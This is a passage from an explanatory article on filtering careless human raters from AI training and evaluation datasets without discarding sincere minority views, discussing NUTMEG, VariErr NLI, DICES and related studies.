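4. If the rater is spamming, draw an answer from their personal habits, ξ.

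Researchers see only the ratings and each rater's group, so NUTMEG estimates the rest with variational Bayes, which adjusts approximate probabilities for the unknowns until they fit the ratings as well as possible. The starting assumption for θ, a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, favours values near 0 or 1, since raters tend to be either mostly reliable or mostly unreliable.

When nobody from a group has rated an item, the model finds items on which the other groups gave the same answers and averages the missing group's answers to those. This assumes the groups' answers are independent, which Ivey and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue.

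### Two groups with a random rater in each

Suppose 11 people in two groups judge whether ten requests to a chatbot are harmful. One group has six attentive raters, the other has three, and each also has one rater who answers at random. The attentive raters in the two groups agree on six requests and give opposite answers on the other four. Each random rater matches each group's attentive answers on five of the ten.

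The larger group wins every overall vote. If spam is split evenly between two options, a rater's expected match rate is θ + (1 − θ)/2, so competence is twice the match rate minus 1. Leaving the starting assumptions aside, the two approaches give these scores:

| Rater | Match with overall majority | Competence, one true answer | Match with own group's majority | Competence, one true answer per group |
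|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, attentive (6) | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Larger group, random (1) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Smaller group, attentive (3) | 60% | 0.2 | 100% | 1 |
| Smaller group, random (1) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A filter that requires 70% agreement with the overall majority removes five people, three of whom read every request. On the four contested requests, a third of attentive raters hold the smaller group's view, but none of the raters left after filtering do. A 55% cut-off would keep those three raters in this example. But over ten requests, a rater answering at random has a 38% chance of matching the majority at least six times, and would then look as competent as they do.

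The competence scores also determine how much each vote counts. A "harmful" answer from a rater with a competence of 0.9 raises the odds that this is the true answer 19-fold. At a competence of 0.2, it raises them only 1.5-fold, so three such votes raise them about 3.4-fold, far less than one vote from the larger group. Comparing raters with their own group restores the smaller group's influence and still gives the two random raters no weight. A random rater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten of their group's answers.

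### Results on simulated and real ratings

Ivey and colleagues first simulated 150 raters labelling 500 two-option items, with five ratings per item. A majority group made up 80% of the raters and a minority group 20%. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from 0 to 100%, and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25%.

As the groups disagreed on more items, the older models increasingly gave the wrong answer for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers and did about as well as the older models for the majority. Its competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As spamming rose from 0 to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by about 4%.

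NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when they rarely disagreed, and spam made this worse. Groups rarely disagree on near-consensus items, where false dissent is already the main problem. The model draws each group's answer independently, with every option equally likely, so it doesn't treat a stray answer in one group as less credible when nearly everyone else agrees.

For a test on real data, the researchers used POPQUORN, a collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings that includes the raters' gender, age, race and education. They reduced the five-point ratings to two options and trained a language model, ModernBERT, to predict each group's answers, using either the unfiltered ratings or labels from NUTMEG, MACE or majority voting. On politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers best. On offensiveness, the differences between the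 methods weren't significant, perhaps because people disagreed about those texts for reasons unrelated to the recorded groups.

The comparison tested predictions on different raters but kept all of their answers, including any careless ones. The scores therefore reflect how well the predictions match both noise and opinion, which limits what we can learn from them about removing noise.

NUTMEG also produces one answer per group for each item, while distributional alignment requires the percentage of the group that gave each answer. The group's answer is "disagree" whether 3% or 20% of young adults agree that the Holocaust is a myth. Researchers could instead count the original answers, using the competence scores to give unreliable raters less weight, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

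### Where group membership is not enough

NUTMEG can protect dissent only when it follows the groups researchers recorded. If one attentive member of the larger group in the example always sided with the smaller group, that rater would match the larger group 60% of the time and get a competence of 0.2. Much real disagreement may not follow recorded groups. In PluriHarms, for example, raters' recorded traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined four datasets on toxicity and hate speech and found significant effects of raters' gender and race, but concluded that such datasets may hold too little information for a thorough analysis of raters' behaviour.

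For data without demographic records, Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by how they answer. This could put people who tick "no" throughout in a group of their own, because their answers are very similar. NUTMEG would then record "no" as that group's sincere view.

If a small group has one attentive member and one who answers at random, they will disagree on about half of the two-option items, and you can't tell from their answers which one is reading the questions. In the simulations, when the minority made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its answers. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy would have needed more than 15 ratings per item, mainly because with five randomly chosen raters per item, about 59% of items get no rating from a 10% minority. Recruiting more members of that group helps more than adding raters in general.

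NUTMEG fails most seriously when careless raters are concentrated in one group, as they seem to be among opt-in poll respondents who claim to be under 30. Suppose three of the smaller group's four members tick "harmless" for all ten requests, while the fourth reads them and judges five to be harmful. The group's majority answer is always "harmless", so the three careless members get a competence of 1 and the attentive member gets 0. The simulations did not cover this case, because their spammers answered at random and the researchers assigned spamming rates without regard to group.

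### Asking raters to explain and recheck

Researchers can also ask raters for evidence that they read the item. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four trained annotators each gave 500 sentence pairs one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

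The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own reason. In one example, a text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to decide whether this fits with a price of up to $5. One annotator marked a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for it, while two of the other three accepted that reason. The label is an error under the main rule but would stand under an alternative rule based on the other annotators' votes.

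Annotators still accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons (89%). Rejecting the rest left 129 of the 878 distinct labels without support. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after removing the reasons annotators had rejected themselves, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only reasons that colleagues accepted. After annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the 500 pairs still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the original disagreement was deliberate.

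According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), repeated judgments like these let researchers estimate both how consistent each annotator is and how much annotators differ from one another. That addresses the problem with single-round ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms. For questions of value, the rule based on people's own second judgments is safer than the one based on colleagues' judgments, since colleagues may reject a reason only because they don't share the belief behind it. But people saw everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so someone who changed their mind may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than careless the first time.

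The main obstacle is the time the check takes. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, which comes to about 20 minutes of work per pair across all annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to automate the check by giving GPT-4 the same reasons. Of the 100 labels it found most suspicious, 46 were errors, so deleting all 100 would have removed more valid labels than errors. Using the other annotators' votes to pick 100 labels found 47 errors, and picking at random would have found about 15. The researchers tested the method only on language inference, with trained annotators, and paid survey workers may put less effort into their reasons.

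*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of people's preferences between AI responses, collected using both written reasons and attention tests. Raters gave written reasons for 28% of their choices. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests in which only one response had anything to do with the request. For example, someone asks for a school science essay, and the irrelevant responses are about a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The project removed people who failed two or more of these tests. In all, it removed more than 350 people for failing several quality or performance checks.

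The essay test doesn't depend on values, so a person can hold any minority view and still pass. Kraus and Kroll use the term "manifest content" for tasks whose answer anyone can observe, such as counting the words in a document. Disagreement on these tasks is almost always error, so they are better than the contested questions for finding careless raters.

### Removing raters by rule, and who they are

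In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed raters based on how they worked, looking for people who spent suspiciously little time on the conversations or gave every conversation the same label. They calculated how often each rater's time on a conversation fell below a half, a third and a quarter of the 120-second median. They then decided by hand whom to remove, and cut 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350 and 13 of 173 in a larger companion set.

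These criteria are better than agreement with the majority because a thoughtful dissenter can still take time and vary their labels. Experts had rated about 60% of the DICES-350 conversations as at least debatable, so a sincere rater would be unlikely to find all 350 equally safe. Agreement with experts would have been a poor test, since the expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. But the time limits may flag sincere raters who read fast, and the final choice was made by hand, which makes it hard for others to repeat.

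Subtracting the numbers of raters before and after shows whom the filter removed:

| Group in DICES-350 | Removed | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 of 61 | 23% |
| Women | 5 of 62 | 8% |
| Millennials | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Generation Z | 7 of 56 | 13% |
| Black | 6 of 29 | 21% |
| Asian | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| White | 5 of 30 | 17% |
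| Latine | 0 of 22 | 0% |

The filter removed men nearly three times as often as women. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the filter were unrelated to gender, but this is only suggestive because there are several comparisons in the table. Men's share of the raters fell from 50% to 45%, a small change, but the project had recruited people to balance the groups. Most of the racial differences are too small to interpret.

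Attention checks can also remove some groups more than others, but not always the same groups. In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, 55 of 407 American college students failed at least one check. Failure was unrelated to gender or age, but Black students failed more often. Dropping all 55 barely changed the reliability of the study's scales, so doing so here would have removed some Black students' answers for almost no gain in reliability.

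Filters can also remove people with particular psychological traits. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compared 33 people excluded for repeatedly failing attention checks with 919 who passed every criterion. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. Some of these differences may be false, because people who carelessly tick answers on a list of rare symptoms appear to have many of them. Recorded ages and ethnicities can also be false, as in the opt-in polls.

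Even if the excluded people really were careless, removing them shrinks their groups in the data. Researchers can give the remaining members more weight, but this assumes that the removed people hold similar views. Bounds like those in the political violence studies avoid that assumption. Re-scoring models under several assumed shares of careless raters shows whether the choice of filter matters. Publishing results with and without the excluded people lets readers judge the effect of removing them, as with the inconsistency filter in PluriHarms, which would have raised the average harm rating.

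### Whether predictable disagreement is sincere

Some researchers argue that disagreement must carry information if a model can learn to predict it. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory. For each concern, an annotator marked a tweet as expressing the virtue, the vice or neither. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict each annotator's labels on unseen tweets.

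Ren and colleagues compared three versions of BERT using the F1 score, which combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds. Standard BERT, which predicts the same label for every annotator, scored 62.6 out of 100. Adding three numbers per annotator, one for how strongly they lean towards each label, raised the score to 66.8. A version that also learned how each annotator responds to different texts scored 72.8. The gains were largest for authority and purity, on which the annotators agreed less than on care and fairness. Ren and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a pattern a model can learn rather than noise.

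The result rules out mostly random answering, because nobody can predict random answers, but the annotators could still have been careless in a regular way. A model could learn after a few examples that someone always ticks "neither", and would then predict that person's answers better than those of any thoughtful annotator. About 4 of the 10 points gained came from the three numbers per annotator, which describe only which labels a person tends to use. The model did about as well with a simple count of how often each annotator had used each label in place of these numbers. Such a tendency may reflect a real moral outlook, such as seeing harm in many places, or a habit of clicking the same box.

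The other 6 points are better evidence that people were reading, because they depend on the text. But an annotator who skims for words such as "help" or "hurt" would also respond predictably to the text.

A similar ambiguity affects attempts to predict which texts will divide people. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tested how well models can predict from an argument's text whether four annotators will disagree about the values behind it. Models trained directly on this question had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and checking whether they differed did worse than guessing, with scores of 0.25 to 0.36.

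An argument counted as subjective if even one annotator's labels differed. Suppose three annotators read carefully and always agree, while the fourth marks every value as absent without reading. The four will then disagree only when a value is plainly present. A model could predict this disagreement perfectly from the text, although nobody who read the arguments disagreed about them.

Evidence from outside the labels would help separate the two explanations. According to Ren and colleagues, the creators of the tweet collection recorded the annotators' political views and their scores on a moral questionnaire, but this data was not available for the analysis. If annotators who labelled many tweets as violations of purity also scored high on purity in the questionnaire, their labels would be more likely to reflect their beliefs.
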